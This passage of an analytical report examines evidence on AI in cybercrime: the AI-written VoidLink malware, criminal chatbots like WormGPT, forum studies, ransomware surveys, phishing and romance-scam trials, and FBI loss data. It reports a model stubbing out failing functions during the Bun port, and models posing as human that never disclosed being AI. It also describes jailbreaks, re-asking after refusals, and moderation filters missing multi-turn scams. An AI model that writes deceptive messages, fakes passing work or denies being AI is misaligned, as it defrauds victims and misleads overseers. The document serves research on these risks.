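The speed is the most convincing of these arguments. A disciplined human team could also follow a style guide. The replication started from a finished design, so it didn't test whether one person and a model could have produced that design. VoidLink itself began from a small existing program, though Check Point believes the model rewrote it from end to end. Elastic, which independently obtained source code for part of VoidLink, called Check Point's evidence compelling. The case that AI wrote most of VoidLink is strong, but the claim that only one person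 was involved is weaker, because several people could have used the same tool.

In 2022, Codex struggled to design anything that extended beyond one module. Little more than three years later, an AI tool planned VoidLink, a program written in three languages, divided up the work and wrote most of the code. The developer still contributed a great deal. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest* (2026) credits him with deep security knowledge and a disciplined method of giving the model detailed specifications. VoidLink is therefore evidence of what AI can add to an expert's work, but weak evidence of what a beginner could build. Check Point's January account describes how VoidLink was developed, but names no victims and doesn't report what the program achieved in an attack.

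VoidLink also shows why such cases are hard to count. Experienced analysts who examined the finished program mistook it for the work of human experts, and without the open folder they might never have corrected the mistake. Check Point notes that most of its evidence on criminals' use of AI comes from forums, where the work is fairly unsophisticated, while more capable developers leave far fewer traces. The lack of other well-documented cases is therefore weak evidence about how many programs like VoidLink exist.

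### The port of Bun

Legitimate programmers publish their methods and results, so their work gives a better idea of what the tools can do. Developers use Bun to run and package JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, and it has more than 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026, its creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust.

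The original version of Bun had 535,496 lines, excluding comments. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, says that rewriting it with an Anthropic model took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at the company's standard prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year. At the busiest times, around 64 copies of the model worked in parallel. For each copy that wrote code, at least two others looked for mistakes. The first full version failed to compile, with about 16,000 errors, which the copies divided among themselves and fixed.

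The port had advantages that a malware developer would rarely have. The model was translating a working program, so it had an exact description of what every part should do. It could also check its work against existing tests, which made more than a million checks on each of the three platforms for which Sumner gives figures. Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the process and correcting it. At one point, the model started substituting empty placeholders for functions that would not compile. The finished port still introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed.

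Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and sells the model he used, so his account is partly a company's report on its own product. But others can inspect the result. Willison (2026) searched an installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found the names of 563 files from the Rust version, so Anthropic's customers were already running the translated program.

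The Bun translation makes Check Point's account of VoidLink more believable. If one engineer can supervise the translation of half a million lines in 11 days, writing 88,000 new lines in a week is not absurd, even though original work is harder. The Bun translation cost $165,000, which a successful ransomware gang could afford but most beginners could not.

### Whether code held criminals back

Writing code was probably not the main obstacle for most cybercriminals. Hughes and colleagues describe how they could rent ransomware and buy access to networks, and USDoD had prospered without programming. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that almost all the notable AI tools on underground forums in 2025 were advertised as helping with phishing, and that many offered much the same technical functions as conventional tools. Sellers of chatbots such as WormGPT therefore seem to have expected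 at least as much demand for deceptive messages as for new programs.

Writing code was a bigger obstacle for attackers who needed something original. A group that wants to stay hidden in a well-defended company's cloud servers for months can't rely on a kit that every security firm has studied. Spy agencies and the richest gangs could pay a team to write something new, but a capable developer working alone usually couldn't finish a project of that size. VoidLink suggests that such a developer now can, which would mean more people can make advanced malware, though not that beginners have become experts.

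VoidLink is mostly useful after a break-in, so its operator still needs a way into a victim's computers and a way to profit from the access. Check Point watched VoidLink's developer add to it quickly during its first weeks, when few defenders knew about it. One week of very fast coding is not much evidence about whether the developer can keep the program hidden and working for years while security firms study each new version.

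## Cybercrime forums and security firms' figures, 2023 to 2026

Few criminals leave their planning documents in the open, as VoidLink's developer did, so researchers studying how ordinary cybercriminals use language models mostly have to read their forum posts. Security firms more often ask victims. The two methods give very different results. Most forum members found models little help with hacking, while a survey published in October 2026 linked AI to 84 per cent of ransomware attacks.

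### WormGPT and FraudGPT

In the summer of 2023, sellers on criminal forums began to advertise chatbots that would answer any request. The best known was WormGPT. *Cybercriminals can’t agree on GPTs*, a study of four forums by the security firm Sophos, describes WormGPT's brief history. Its developers launched it in June as a private, paid service and promoted it with posters and sample answers. They said it ran on GPT-J 6B, an open-weight model released in 2021. In early August they barred some subjects, including payment-card fraud and fraudulent business emails, and a day later they closed the service, blaming press attention.

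In their closing announcement, WormGPT's developers described it as "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". They wrote that anyone could get results as good or better with a well-known jailbreak, which is a way of getting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. Hughes and colleagues quote a very similar statement, with the product's name removed, in which the sellers add that anyone could use GPT-J 6B directly. If WormGPT did run on that model, its customers got a chatbot that refused less than ChatGPT but was much less capable. That might be good enough for a fraudulent email, though ChatGPT would often write one too if the request looked innocent. It was not much use for malware. One customer complained that his licence had stopped working, and members of two forums called the project a scam.

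Forum members accused FraudGPT's sellers of the same thing. The sellers claimed that FraudGPT could write malware that antivirus software would miss. When someone on Hackforums asked whether this was true, another member was sceptical. Sophos did not identify the model behind FraudGPT, and could not tell how much WormGPT had helped in any real attack.

Eight other products turned up on the same forums. Some were free, and a few were advertised as tools for security testers. XXXGPT cost $90 a month, but a member who tried the demonstration found that it refused to write malware. Evil-GPT cost $10, and a reviewer thought it too inaccurate for hacking questions or complex malware but perhaps worth buying to play with. Trend Micro, another security firm, said WolfGPT appeared to be a thin layer of code around ChatGPT. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) summarises an earlier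 academic study that examined 212 malicious services and found only eight language models behind them. Because most criminal chatbots on sale were the same few models under different names, the number of them is a poor measure of what criminals can do.

### Forum opinion in 2023

On two of the four cybercrime forums Sophos studied, it found fewer than 100 posts about AI, but almost 1,000 about cryptocurrencies over a comparable period. Sophos had expected AI to be widely discussed. Much of the AI-related trade was in stolen ChatGPT accounts. Members also shared jailbreaks, most of which were already on social media and YouTube.

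On Exploit and XSS, two established Russian-language forums with more skilled members, people mostly discussed what AI might do later, such as imitating voices. On Breach Forums and Hackforums, where more of the members are beginners, people experimented with AI and posted password stealers and programs for controlling other people's computers. Nearly all were written in Python, and none were new or sophisticated. Beginners often could not get past ChatGPT's refusals, and those who succeeded often did not understand the errors in its code.

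Some experienced members were cautious because they thought AI-written code might be easier to detect, and others because they worried that the police could read their ChatGPT requests. XSS's administrator set up a forum chatbot based on GPT-3.5, but it refused to help members write malware. Another XSS member shared a malware-spreading scheme he had developed with ChatGPT, along with screenshots that showed his full name and what seemed to be his face.

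The successful uses were more mundane. People used models for routine programming and for converting code from one language to another, and someone suggested ChatGPT as a better translator than Google for approaching foreign targets. Sophos called its work exploratory and did not draw a systematic sample, so its findings can't be used to estimate the proportion of criminals who used AI. But Sophos sells protection, so it had no commercial reason to report that the threat was smaller than expected.

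### How the Cambridge researchers sampled the forums

The Cambridge study by Hughes and colleagues covers many more forums over a longer period. They searched their university's collection of forum posts for words such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "vibe coding" (having a model write a program without paying much attention to the code). The search produced 808,526 threads, most of them older than ChatGPT, and they kept the 97,895 that began between 1 November 2022 and 10 December 2025. They later extended the period to 10 July 2026 in a revision, bringing the total to 175,290. Many of these threads have little to do with AI, since forum members use words like "model" and "prompt" for other things.

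To follow changes over time, the researchers used software that groups threads with similar content. It sorted the first sample into 122 topics, 11 of them about AI, and the AI topics never drew more than 100 threads in a month. This is an undercount, because the software had left 43.7 per cent of the threads on six boards devoted to AI without a topic.

They also read and analysed 3,203 threads. They chose 300 at random across forums and dates, and another 300 from across the topics. For the other 2,603, they asked a language model running on their own computers to find discussions of AI-assisted coding and hacking. About a fifth of its choices were irrelevant, and it nearly always put the relevant ones in the wrong category. Its selection also made AI-assisted coding look far more important than it was. The random samples showed that other uses of AI, which the model had not been asked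 to find, were much more common. One researcher then read over 20,000 more discussions.

### What forum members used AI for

Most of the practical use was in schemes that earn little per item and depend on volume. Some members fill websites with text to attract visitors from search engines, then sell advertising. From 2024 they complained of falling income, which they blamed on Google's AI summaries and on people asking chatbots instead of searching. They responded by using models to produce more pages. Others sold AI-written e-books or ran social media bots, often earning a few hundred dollars a week, but still had to edit the text and disguise the automation.

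Romance scammers and people who sell sexual chat under a false identity had used ready-made pictures and videos long before ChatGPT. Some now used AI to talk to more people at once, and others used it to make a smaller number of conversations more convincing. They also lost business to AI. Forum members reported that potential victims were turning to companion chatbots and that people had become more suspicious of automated messages. One member advised another, who worked with a real woman, to advertise that fact and charge more.

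The researchers found no significant evidence that beginners had used models to learn hacking or build working tools. They also found no credible account of a forum member using a language model to discover a new vulnerability or make malware meaningfully better. People who could already program saved time, mainly in their day jobs and hobbies. They knew what to ask for and could spot mistakes, which the beginners in DFRLab's ChatGPT trial had failed to do. When one member posted instructions for disguising malware with the Chinese model DeepSeek, another replied that such methods would make a security analyst's job much easier.

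Forum members preferred mainstream products to chatbots made for crime. They often asked for free access to the crime chatbots but rarely described doing anything useful with them, and discussion of these chatbots fell from early 2024. Jailbreaks for mainstream models then became harder to find, and from late 2024 most stopped working within days or a week. Some members switched to open-weight models, where a jailbreak keeps working because the developer can't change the user's copy, but found them slower and generally much worse. Hughes and colleagues, who are critical of the AI industry, concluded that safeguards deter large-scale use by beginners, even though determined users can get round them.

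### Why hired services made AI less useful

Hughes and colleagues attribute the small effect to the tools and services that criminals already rented. The seller of a rented attack maintains it, whereas a beginner who asks a model for a program has to test and repair the code himself. Beginners also found the free scripts on the forums more useful than AI coding tools.

Events in 2026 also support the researchers' view that criminals struggle more with running the business than with writing code. From January, forum members adopted Anthropic's Claude for coding on a large scale, as legitimate programmers were doing. Many then announced finished software and complained that they couldn't make money from it. Prices for programming work fell, and some members supplemented their income from fraud with low-paid manual jobs. Slow uptake can't explain the modest effect in 2026, because use was widespread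 by then. Coding had become cheaper for everyone, so nobody gained much of an advantage.

The researchers offer other reasons why new methods spread slowly. Criminals have no investors to pay for failed experiments, and nothing protects a new venture from predatory rivals. Beginners also join forums for company and status, which a chatbot can't give them.

Hughes and colleagues set out two scenarios as limits on what might happen. In "Vibercrime", the smaller change, skilled criminals become somewhat more productive, and one programmer may work for several gangs. Newcomers release poor products they don't understand and can't maintain, but the trade is organised as before. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", one person can buy a packaged system that does a gang's work, which changes how the trade is organised. Some human labour remains, but it is less skilled, and the owners of these systems compete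 fiercely for hijacked computers and customers.

Up to July 2026, the researchers saw elements of both, though mostly the first. Bot operators came closest to the second, since they already ran large automated systems and used AI to make them look human. Talk of agents increased in 2026, but it was mostly about dull administrative tasks. In the data up to December 2025, the researchers found almost no discussion of using agents to run criminal services, and no market for it.

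### Uncensored open-weight models

Lin and colleagues studied the supply of uncensored models, which don't refuse harmful requests, on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. It hosted over 700,000 language models by June 2024. Testing them all would have taken too long, so the researchers used the uploaders' descriptions, which often list the earlier model a new one came from and its training data. If someone retrained an uncensored model on a collection of harmful answers, the result is probably uncensored too.

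The team built a network of these family relationships, labelled 1,218 models known to be uncensored and 171 sets of training data, and used software to infer the remaining labels. The software classified 11,598 of the network's 17,104 models as uncensored. The researchers tested a random 84 of those, and all 84 were uncensored. The classification therefore seems reliable, but the 17,104 models were not a random sample of Hugging Face, so the result doesn't mean that two-thirds of open-weight models are uncensored.

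The download figures are weaker evidence of crime. Twenty-five of the uncensored models had each passed a million downloads. The most popular, Mistral-7B-v0.1, had passed 19 million, but it is a general-purpose model that the French company Mistral released without built-in moderation, and many legitimate developers have used it.

The team searched seven directories of AI tools and identified 188 web applications whose underlying models it could trace. Of these, 52 used uncensored models, as did another 229 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub, most of which offered unrestricted chat. The team counted four kinds of use as malicious: sexual role-play (some of it involving children), sexual storytelling, help with hacking and the writing of malicious code. Much of what the study counts has nothing to do with fraud or break-ins. Muah.AI, one of the applications, had over 14,000 active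 users, many of them paying $19.99 a month.

Lin and colleagues found only 32 listings related to uncensored models on three criminal forums. This fits the Cambridge finding that few criminals on open forums relied on such models, even though thousands were free to download. In the listings, experienced users gave newcomers detailed instructions and scripts for building their own substitutes for WormGPT and FraudGPT, so newcomers who followed them had less reason to pay for the originals. Hughes and colleagues saw little of this kind of help.

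### What open forums miss

Anyone can join the forums in the Cambridge collection, so the researchers couldn't see invitation-only groups, private conversations or the larger gangs. They deliberately left out state hackers and serious organised crime. They found almost no first-hand evidence of deepfakes in company fraud, for example, but thought more professional groups might be using them elsewhere.

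Successful users may also keep quiet. Hughes and colleagues reply that a method that worked would soon produce guides, tools and services for sale, as earlier innovations had, and that sellers would boast about it. The argument is persuasive for cheap methods that many people could copy, but much less so for someone like VoidLink's developer, who had nothing to gain from teaching others. The researchers also acknowledge that some of the trade may have moved to Telegram and Discord. Their data stop on 10 July 2026, before the AI-run ARTEX intrusions of that autumn.

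### The claim that AI is linked to 84 per cent of ransomware attacks

The 84 per cent figure comes from a survey that the security firm Semperis published on 14 October 2026. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* reported that criminals had used AI in more than eight out of ten attacks. Semperis questioned 1,200 IT and security professionals in nine countries. All of them worked at organisations that had suffered at least one successful attack, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees’ homes and families* (2026).

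Semperis's *Ransomware Risk Report* combines two figures in its total. Forty per cent of respondents said they had been victims of an AI-based attack, and 44 per cent said attackers had exploited their own AI agents or systems. An intruder who takes over a company's AI assistant with a stolen password doesn't need his own model, so the second figure measures attacks on a new target and is weak evidence of criminals' use of AI. Chris Inglis, a former US cyber official who sits on Semperis's board, told CBS News that such intruders probably get in through a weakness that already existed.

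The 84 per cent total is also suspicious. It is exactly the sum of 40 and 44, so nobody was counted as having suffered both. If the two were unrelated, about 18 per cent of respondents should have reported both, and the total would be about 66 per cent. Either respondents could choose only one answer or Semperis added two figures that overlap.

The results for France raise further doubts. According to Clubic's *En France, 1 attaque par ransomware sur 5 aurait exploité les systèmes*, 20 per cent of the attacks there exploited the victim's AI systems, but attackers used AI in only 1 per cent, compared with 40 per cent across all nine countries. Ransomware gangs work internationally, so such a large difference in their use of AI is hard to believe. It is more likely that people in France understood or answered the question differently, especially as victims can seldom tell when attackers have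 used AI.

Semperis also describes 84 per cent as a share of attacks, but it surveyed victims, and 69 per cent of them had been hit more than once in a year. The firm sells protection and recovery for identity systems, which control who can log in to a company's network. In its report, the firm warns that attackers use AI against these systems and that only half of victims had dedicated backups for them.

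### Other firms' figures

IBM's estimate is much lower. Nairametrics' *AI cyberattacks surge 56%, cost businesses $6.04 million per breach* (2026) reports IBM's finding that just over a quarter of organisations that suffered a malicious attack said AI had driven it. That was a 56 per cent increase, so the figure a year earlier must have been about 16 per cent. Deepfake impersonation made up 45 per cent of these attacks and AI-generated malware 19 per cent, so the malware affected about 5 per cent of the organisations attacked, if they recognised it correctly. IBM also found that AI-driven attacks cost about $1 million more on average than others, but AI may not have caused the extra cost, since attackers may use it more often against large companies.

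Infosecurity Magazine's *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness* reports that 65 per cent of ransomware victims surveyed by Proofpoint, which sells email security, thought AI had made the attack more effective. Forty per cent said the attack got past their defences because the original message or website had looked genuine. But skilled fraudsters made convincing messages before 2022, so a convincing message isn't proof of AI. Proofpoint's chief strategy officer said that AI "hasn't fundamentally changed ransomware", though he thought it had materially improved the attacks that lead to it.

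CrowdStrike, another security firm, reported an 89 per cent rise in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" between 2024 and 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly in the Last Year, Warns CrowdStrike* described this as a near-doubling of AI-enabled attacks, but the figure could include attacks in which AI played no part. A gang that uses a model to translate its emails, for example, could count as AI-enabled in every attack it carries out. The figure could then rise because CrowdStrike had identified more gangs that use AI, even if they attacked no more often. The article gives no starting number, so the rise could be from 100 attacks to 189 or from 10,000 to 18,900. CrowdStrike also said that attackers used AI to improve existing methods. It studied the Russian malware that Google calls PROMPTSTEAL and found that it was not meaningfully more effective than traditional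 malware.

If AI had transformed ransomware, the number of attacks or their success rate should have changed sharply. ThreatDown, the business arm of the security firm Malwarebytes, called 2025 the worst year on record but reported an increase of 8 per cent, according to BetaNews' *Remote encryption spearheads ransomware tactics*. Proofpoint's Hornetsecurity (2026) found that the share of surveyed organisations reporting a ransomware attack had fallen from 24 to about 18 per cent, roughly its earlier level. In a survey by Sophos (2026), attackers encrypted data in 56 per cent of attacks, up from 50 per cent in 2025 but well below the 75 per cent of 2023. These figures do not rule out an effect of AI, because defences improved over the same period and attacks might otherwise have fallen further.

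The surveys also differ widely on how many victims paid a ransom. In Semperis's survey, 59 per cent of respondents said their organisation had paid. Sophos's figure was 48 per cent of those whose data had been encrypted, and Hornetsecurity's was around 3 per cent of those attacked. Different samples and questions may explain some of the gap. But a ransom payment appears in a company's accounts, so victims should know whether they paid. If surveys differ nearly twentyfold on that, they are a weak guide to whether the attacker used a language model.

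Securin (2026), a firm that sells AI-based security testing, worked instead from 7,061 confirmed ransomware victims of 117 groups in 2025. Gangs commonly used AI to draft messages, translate and fix scripts, but few of the campaigns it observed depended critically on AI. Securin also said that AI was bringing less skilled people into ransomware. The Cambridge researchers looked for this effect on the forums and did not find it. Securin's announcement gives no count of newcomers, and three established groups accounted for nearly 30 per cent of the victims.

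## Phishing and scams: tests, experiments and reported losses

AI's role is easier to study in fraud than in ransomware, where victims mostly have to guess whether AI helped their attackers. Fraud researchers can send people messages written by a model and by a human, then count how many fall for each. OpenAI's testers judged GPT-4's phishing emails realistic in 2023 but published no response rates. Several teams have since measured how people respond to deceptive messages written by AI, and the FBI has begun to count complaints that mention AI.

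### How developers test for fraud

In the simplest test, the tester gives the model a list of scam requests, such as writing a fake tax demand or a message from a supposed grandchild who urgently needs money. A person or another model then marks each answer as help or refusal. A good list also includes harmless requests that look similar, such as a charity appeal, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

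In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) independently tested whether six released models would write deceptive messages aimed at older people. Each model received 40 requests, some openly malicious and some disguised, and a seventh model graded the answers. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 helped least often. The other four each helped with at least 70 per cent of requests of at least one type.

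Testing a model only once on such a list can make it look safer than it is, because models don't always give the same answer. In a Reuters investigation, reprinted by Carrier Management (2025), Grok refused to write an email asking older people for their life savings, then wrote one a few minutes later in a new chat. If a model refuses nine times in ten, a fraudster who asks ten times has about a 65 per cent chance of getting the email.

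Dave Willner, who led OpenAI's trust and safety team in 2022 and 2023, told Reuters that chatbots generally have three layers of protection: filters on the request, training that makes the model less likely to do harm, and filters on the answer. He called these defences against fraud "deeply imperfect", partly because a company that blocks too many legitimate requests loses customers. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) write in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* that a good phishing email may differ from a legitimate one only in the sender's intentions.

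A long scam is harder to catch because each message may be harmless by itself. Testers therefore also simulate whole conversations and score how the model behaves over many turns. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) found that filters which check one message at a time fail to detect romance scams. The team had a model write 250 week-long conversations between a scammer and a victim, stopping before the scammer asked for money. They then ran the messages through filters from Meta, OpenAI and Google that developers can add to their products. Meta's filter, Llama Guard 3, flagged 97.6 per cent of a comparison set of tax scams but only 2 per cent of the romance scams. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8 per cent of the romance scams, but always for the wrong reason, such as mistaking friendly teasing for harassment. OpenAI's and Google's filters mainly check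 for abusive language, so their failure is less surprising than Meta's.

The team also tested whether models instructed to pose as human would disclose that they were AI. It asked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five direct questions, 20 times each, and no output disclosed it.

Red-teamers also try out impersonations and scam scripts, as OpenAI's specialists did with GPT-4. Meta later automated a phishing test for Llama 3.

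Persuasion tests measure how well a model can change what someone thinks or does. Before OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, it tested political persuasion on more than 3,800 people. Spoken conversations with the model changed opinions 65 per cent as much as conversations with a human did. In another OpenAI test, MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and tries to get money from a second model, which has $100 to give away. GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, often asked for only two or three dollars, so it tended to collect smaller sums than OpenAI's other models did. The test is easy to repeat, but a model has no savings to lose, so its responses are a poor guide to how people would behave.

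### Fraud and capability thresholds

A developer may test for fraud without having decided what result would stop a release. OpenAI came closest to deciding this in December 2023, when its first Preparedness Framework set risk levels for persuasion as well as for cybersecurity, weapons and autonomous models. It removed persuasion in April 2025, saying that the revised framework covered only risks of severe harm and that persuasion did not meet its criteria. It defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules on political manipulation and by investigating misuse, and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions.

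Ordinary fraud is unlikely ever to meet that definition. The FBI received reports of about $21 billion in losses from all internet crime in 2025. Even if one model had caused all of it, the damage would have been far below the hundreds of billions the definition requires. OpenAI still forbids fraud and bans people for it, but its framework no longer has a threshold for how good a model may be at deceiving people.

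Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 set a threshold for fraud. Meta wanted to prevent widespread economic damage from long-running scams, such as automated romance scams. If a model significantly helped criminals cause such damage, Meta would keep it in-house until it had reduced the risk. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. It covers models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, which might include large-scale fraud. The thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy have concerned weapons and automated AI research. Anthropic deals with fraud through its usage policy, and told Reuters that it had banned scammers who used Claude for phishing.

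### Two phishing trials

In their 2024 trial, Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 people, mainly around universities, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. The researchers randomly divided them into four groups. The first group received an ordinary spam email, which the team had altered until it got through email filters. The second received an email written by human phishing experts. For the third, an AI tool searched the web for each person, then wrote and sent a personal message without human help. The fourth group's emails were produced the same way, except that a human could correct the tool's work.

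In the spam group, 12 per cent clicked on the link, compared with 54 per cent for both the experts' email and the AI tool alone, and 56 per cent for the tool with human help. The team concluded that AI now performed as well as human experts.

The trial was too small to show that, because with about 25 people in each group, the true click rates for the experts and the tool could differ by more than 25 percentage points in either direction. The emails also differed, since the experts sent their whole group one general invitation to join a research project, while the tool tailored each message to its reader. The large gap between 12 and 54 per cent mostly shows that a carefully designed email works better than ordinary spam, which was already true before ChatGPT.

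The savings in labour are more convincing. Working by hand, the researchers took about 34 minutes to look up each person and write a personal email. Correcting the tool's work took them under three minutes, and the tool working alone cost about 4 cents per email. The information it found about people was accurate and useful in 88 per cent of cases. These labour savings are what Rodriguez and colleagues call throughput uplift.

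Heiding and colleagues then estimated what the savings would be worth to a criminal. They multiplied the chance of a click by the chance that a click leads to a payment and by the average payment. In their middle scenario, each AI email would earn 0.54 × 0.0235 × $136, or about $1.72. At one email a minute, the criminal would make about $66 an hour more than the average American wage. A human expert who spent half an hour on each email would earn about $3.50 an hour, far less than an ordinary job pays.

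But the experts in the trial had sent the same email to 24 people. If their half-hour of work covered all 24, they would have made about $48 an hour more than the average wage, much closer to the AI tool's $66. The researchers argue that one email would not suit a larger, more varied group. That is plausible, but then the advantage of AI depends on how much the criminal gains from tailoring each message.

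The least certain number in the calculation is the chance that a click leads to a payment. The team found no credible estimate for phishing, so it used rates from legitimate online marketing, where between 0.6 and 7.9 per cent of clicks lead to a sale, depending on the industry. In the middle scenario, 1,000 AI emails would produce 538 clicks and about 13 payments. The team also left out the time a criminal needs to turn a click into money, and acknowledged that its profit estimates were probably too high.

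Heiding and Lermen ran a second trial in 2025, working with Reuters to test 108 older volunteers in California. Reporters used chatbots to create several dozen phishing emails and chose the nine that seemed most likely to work. Each volunteer received one to three of them, and twelve volunteers (11 per cent) clicked.

For comparison, Reuters reported that 5.8 per cent of the test emails Proofpoint's clients sent to their own employees had succeeded. That figure is a share of emails, while the trial's 11 per cent is a share of people, so the two don't show that the AI emails were almost twice as effective. About 4.5 per cent of the 268 emails sent to the volunteers worked. The two groups also differed in age and circumstances, and the volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful. The trial included no phishing emails written by humans, so it shows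 that AI-written emails can deceive older people, but not that they do so more often than human-written ones.

Both trials counted a click as a success, but a thief must also get the victim to hand over details or money, and the payment must go through. One volunteer who clicked, an 85-year-old retired doctor, had recently given his card details to a real scammer. His bank blocked the $200 charge, so he lost nothing, but a phishing trial would already have counted him as a victim.

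Researchers can't ethically steal from people to measure the later steps of a scam, and even sending deceptive emails to real targets is an ethical problem. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) instead showed people AI-written and real phishing emails and asked how suspicious they seemed. These ratings are even less direct evidence of financial losses than clicks are, since people who know they are rating emails may pay more attention than they do to their own inboxes.

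### Romance scams

Gressel and colleagues studied "pig butchering" scams (they call them "romance-baiting"), which end with a fake investment. Between 2022 and 2025 they interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations in South-East Asia. Most were trafficking survivors forced to do the work. The other 30 included managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 per cent of the staff worked on finding victims and winning their trust. Senior staff then took over to ask for money. From late 2024, the researchers also asked about AI, and all 34 people they interviewed in that period said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to polish messages, translate them and draft replies. Three former forced workers gave Reuters similar accounts. These accounts are better evidence of use than posts on criminal forums, because most of the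 interviewees had been forced into the work and had nothing to sell. But the researchers found their interviewees through charities and survivor networks, so the sample may not represent the whole industry.

No interviewee reported that AI had taken over an entire scam, or even the whole period of building trust. The main reason was that forced labour was still cheaper than paying for a model. ChatGPT helped workers in these operations write better and in more languages, but did not replace them. The researchers expect that to change as models become cheaper and police raid more compounds.

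The team ran a week-long experiment on WhatsApp to test whether a model could build trust on its own. Participants believed they were talking to two people, but one was a model, mainly Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with added typing delays and occasional mistakes. The model and the human both followed a plan based on real scammers' manuals, and on the seventh day each asked the participant to install a harmless app. Of the 22 people who finished, about ten (46 per cent) agreed to the model's request and four (18 per cent) to the human's. Participants also reported trusting the model more.

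The human partners were university staff, not professional scammers, and chatted as part of their normal jobs after six hours of training. The human recommended a puzzle game and the model recommended a productivity tool, so some people may have preferred one app to the other. Another ten people had dropped out before the end. Participants had also agreed to talk to both partners for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas a real scammer has to persuade a stranger to keep replying.

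Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than investing one's savings, and Gressel and colleagues say their figures don't predict financial loss. But the experiment suggests that a model could do much of the work that occupies most of the staff in these compounds. Workers now drop people who seem too poor or reply too seldom, and a cheap model could make those people worth pursuing.

### Persuasion and real donations

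The largest experiments on persuasion involved real money. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with ordinary people, champion debaters and professional fundraisers in four studies totalling almost 19,000 conversations. The first three measured changes in political opinion, and the models were more persuasive than every human group.

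In the fourth study, 2,888 people each had a £1 bonus that they could keep or give to Save the Children. Before deciding, some chatted by text with Claude Opus 4.6, some chatted with one of 18 fundraisers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years, and a control group talked to a model about something unrelated. Compared with the control group, people who had talked to Claude gave an average of 21 pence more, and those who had talked to a fundraiser gave 7 pence more. The team describes Claude's effect as more than three times the fundraisers'. That ratio is uncertain because the fundraisers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere between 1.5 and 11.6 pence, but Claude very likely increased donations more than the fundraisers did.

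The donations were tiny, came from money the researchers had provided minutes earlier, and went to a well-known charity that does what it promises. Scam victims give their own money, often a lot of it, to a stranger who is lying. People who readily give away a pound they were just handed may still refuse to send $10,000 to an online acquaintance. Fundraisers who usually work face to face may also have been at a disadvantage in a typed conversation, especially since they could not paste in prepared text.

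When the researchers gave people another £1 about four and a half months later, they detected no remaining effect on donations. That matters less to a scammer than to a charity that wants lasting supporters, because the scammer only needs the victim to stay persuaded until the transfer goes through.

The team also studied why the models were more persuasive. In the opinion studies, a model's messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The number of factual claims in a conversation closely predicted how much people changed their minds, whether or not the claims were accurate. When the researchers limited the models to human speed and message length, the models did no better than debaters who had extra coaching.

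A scammer who pretends to be human can't easily use this advantage, because instant 300-word replies full of facts would look suspicious from someone posing as, for example, a lonely businesswoman. For that reason, Gressel and colleagues limited their model's messages to 10 to 30 words and delayed its replies. The model still won more trust than the humans it was compared with, perhaps because it was more attentive, but those humans were amateurs. Hackenburg and colleagues' finding applies more directly to frauds in which the victim expects long, well-informed answers, such as those involving a fake charity or investment adviser.

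### The FBI's loss figures

The main American record of losses to internet crime comes from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports from victims. In 2025, victims reported losing $20.877 billion, including $8.6 billion to investment fraud. Business email compromise, in which criminals impersonate a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment, accounted for $3 billion. Romance and similar confidence scams accounted for $929 million.

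That year, the FBI separately counted complaints that mentioned AI for the first time. It received 22,364, with losses of more than $893 million, according to PPC Land. These made up 2.2 per cent of all complaints and 4.3 per cent of all losses. Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) puts losses from fraud alone at $17.7 billion, and the AI-related losses equal about 5 per cent of that. The average loss in an AI-related complaint was about $40,000, roughly twice the overall average.

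iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* puts AI-related investment losses at $632 million, about 71 per cent of all AI-related losses. Outside investment fraud, AI-related complaints made up only about 2 per cent of losses.

The 4.3 per cent figure depends on what victims noticed and reported, and they are more likely to recognise a fake celebrity video than a message polished with ChatGPT. The FBI acknowledged that the figure could be too low. It could also include cases where criminals used no AI, such as scams that advertised an imaginary AI trading program. Even when criminals did use AI, they might have succeeded without it. The figure therefore doesn't show how much money AI helped criminals steal, or even the minimum amount.

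Total losses can be compared over time without recognising which crimes involved AI. The totals in the table come from the FBI's annual reports, and the growth rates are calculated from them.

| Year | Reported losses | Change on previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $3.5 billion | |
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | +20% |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | +64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | +49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | +21% |
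| 2024 | $16.6 billion | +33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | +26% |

The first full year in which criminals could use ChatGPT was 2023. Reported losses grew by an average of 43 per cent a year in the three years up to 2022, and by 27 per cent a year in the three years after that. Growth did not speed up, which would have been the obvious sign that AI had suddenly transformed fraud.

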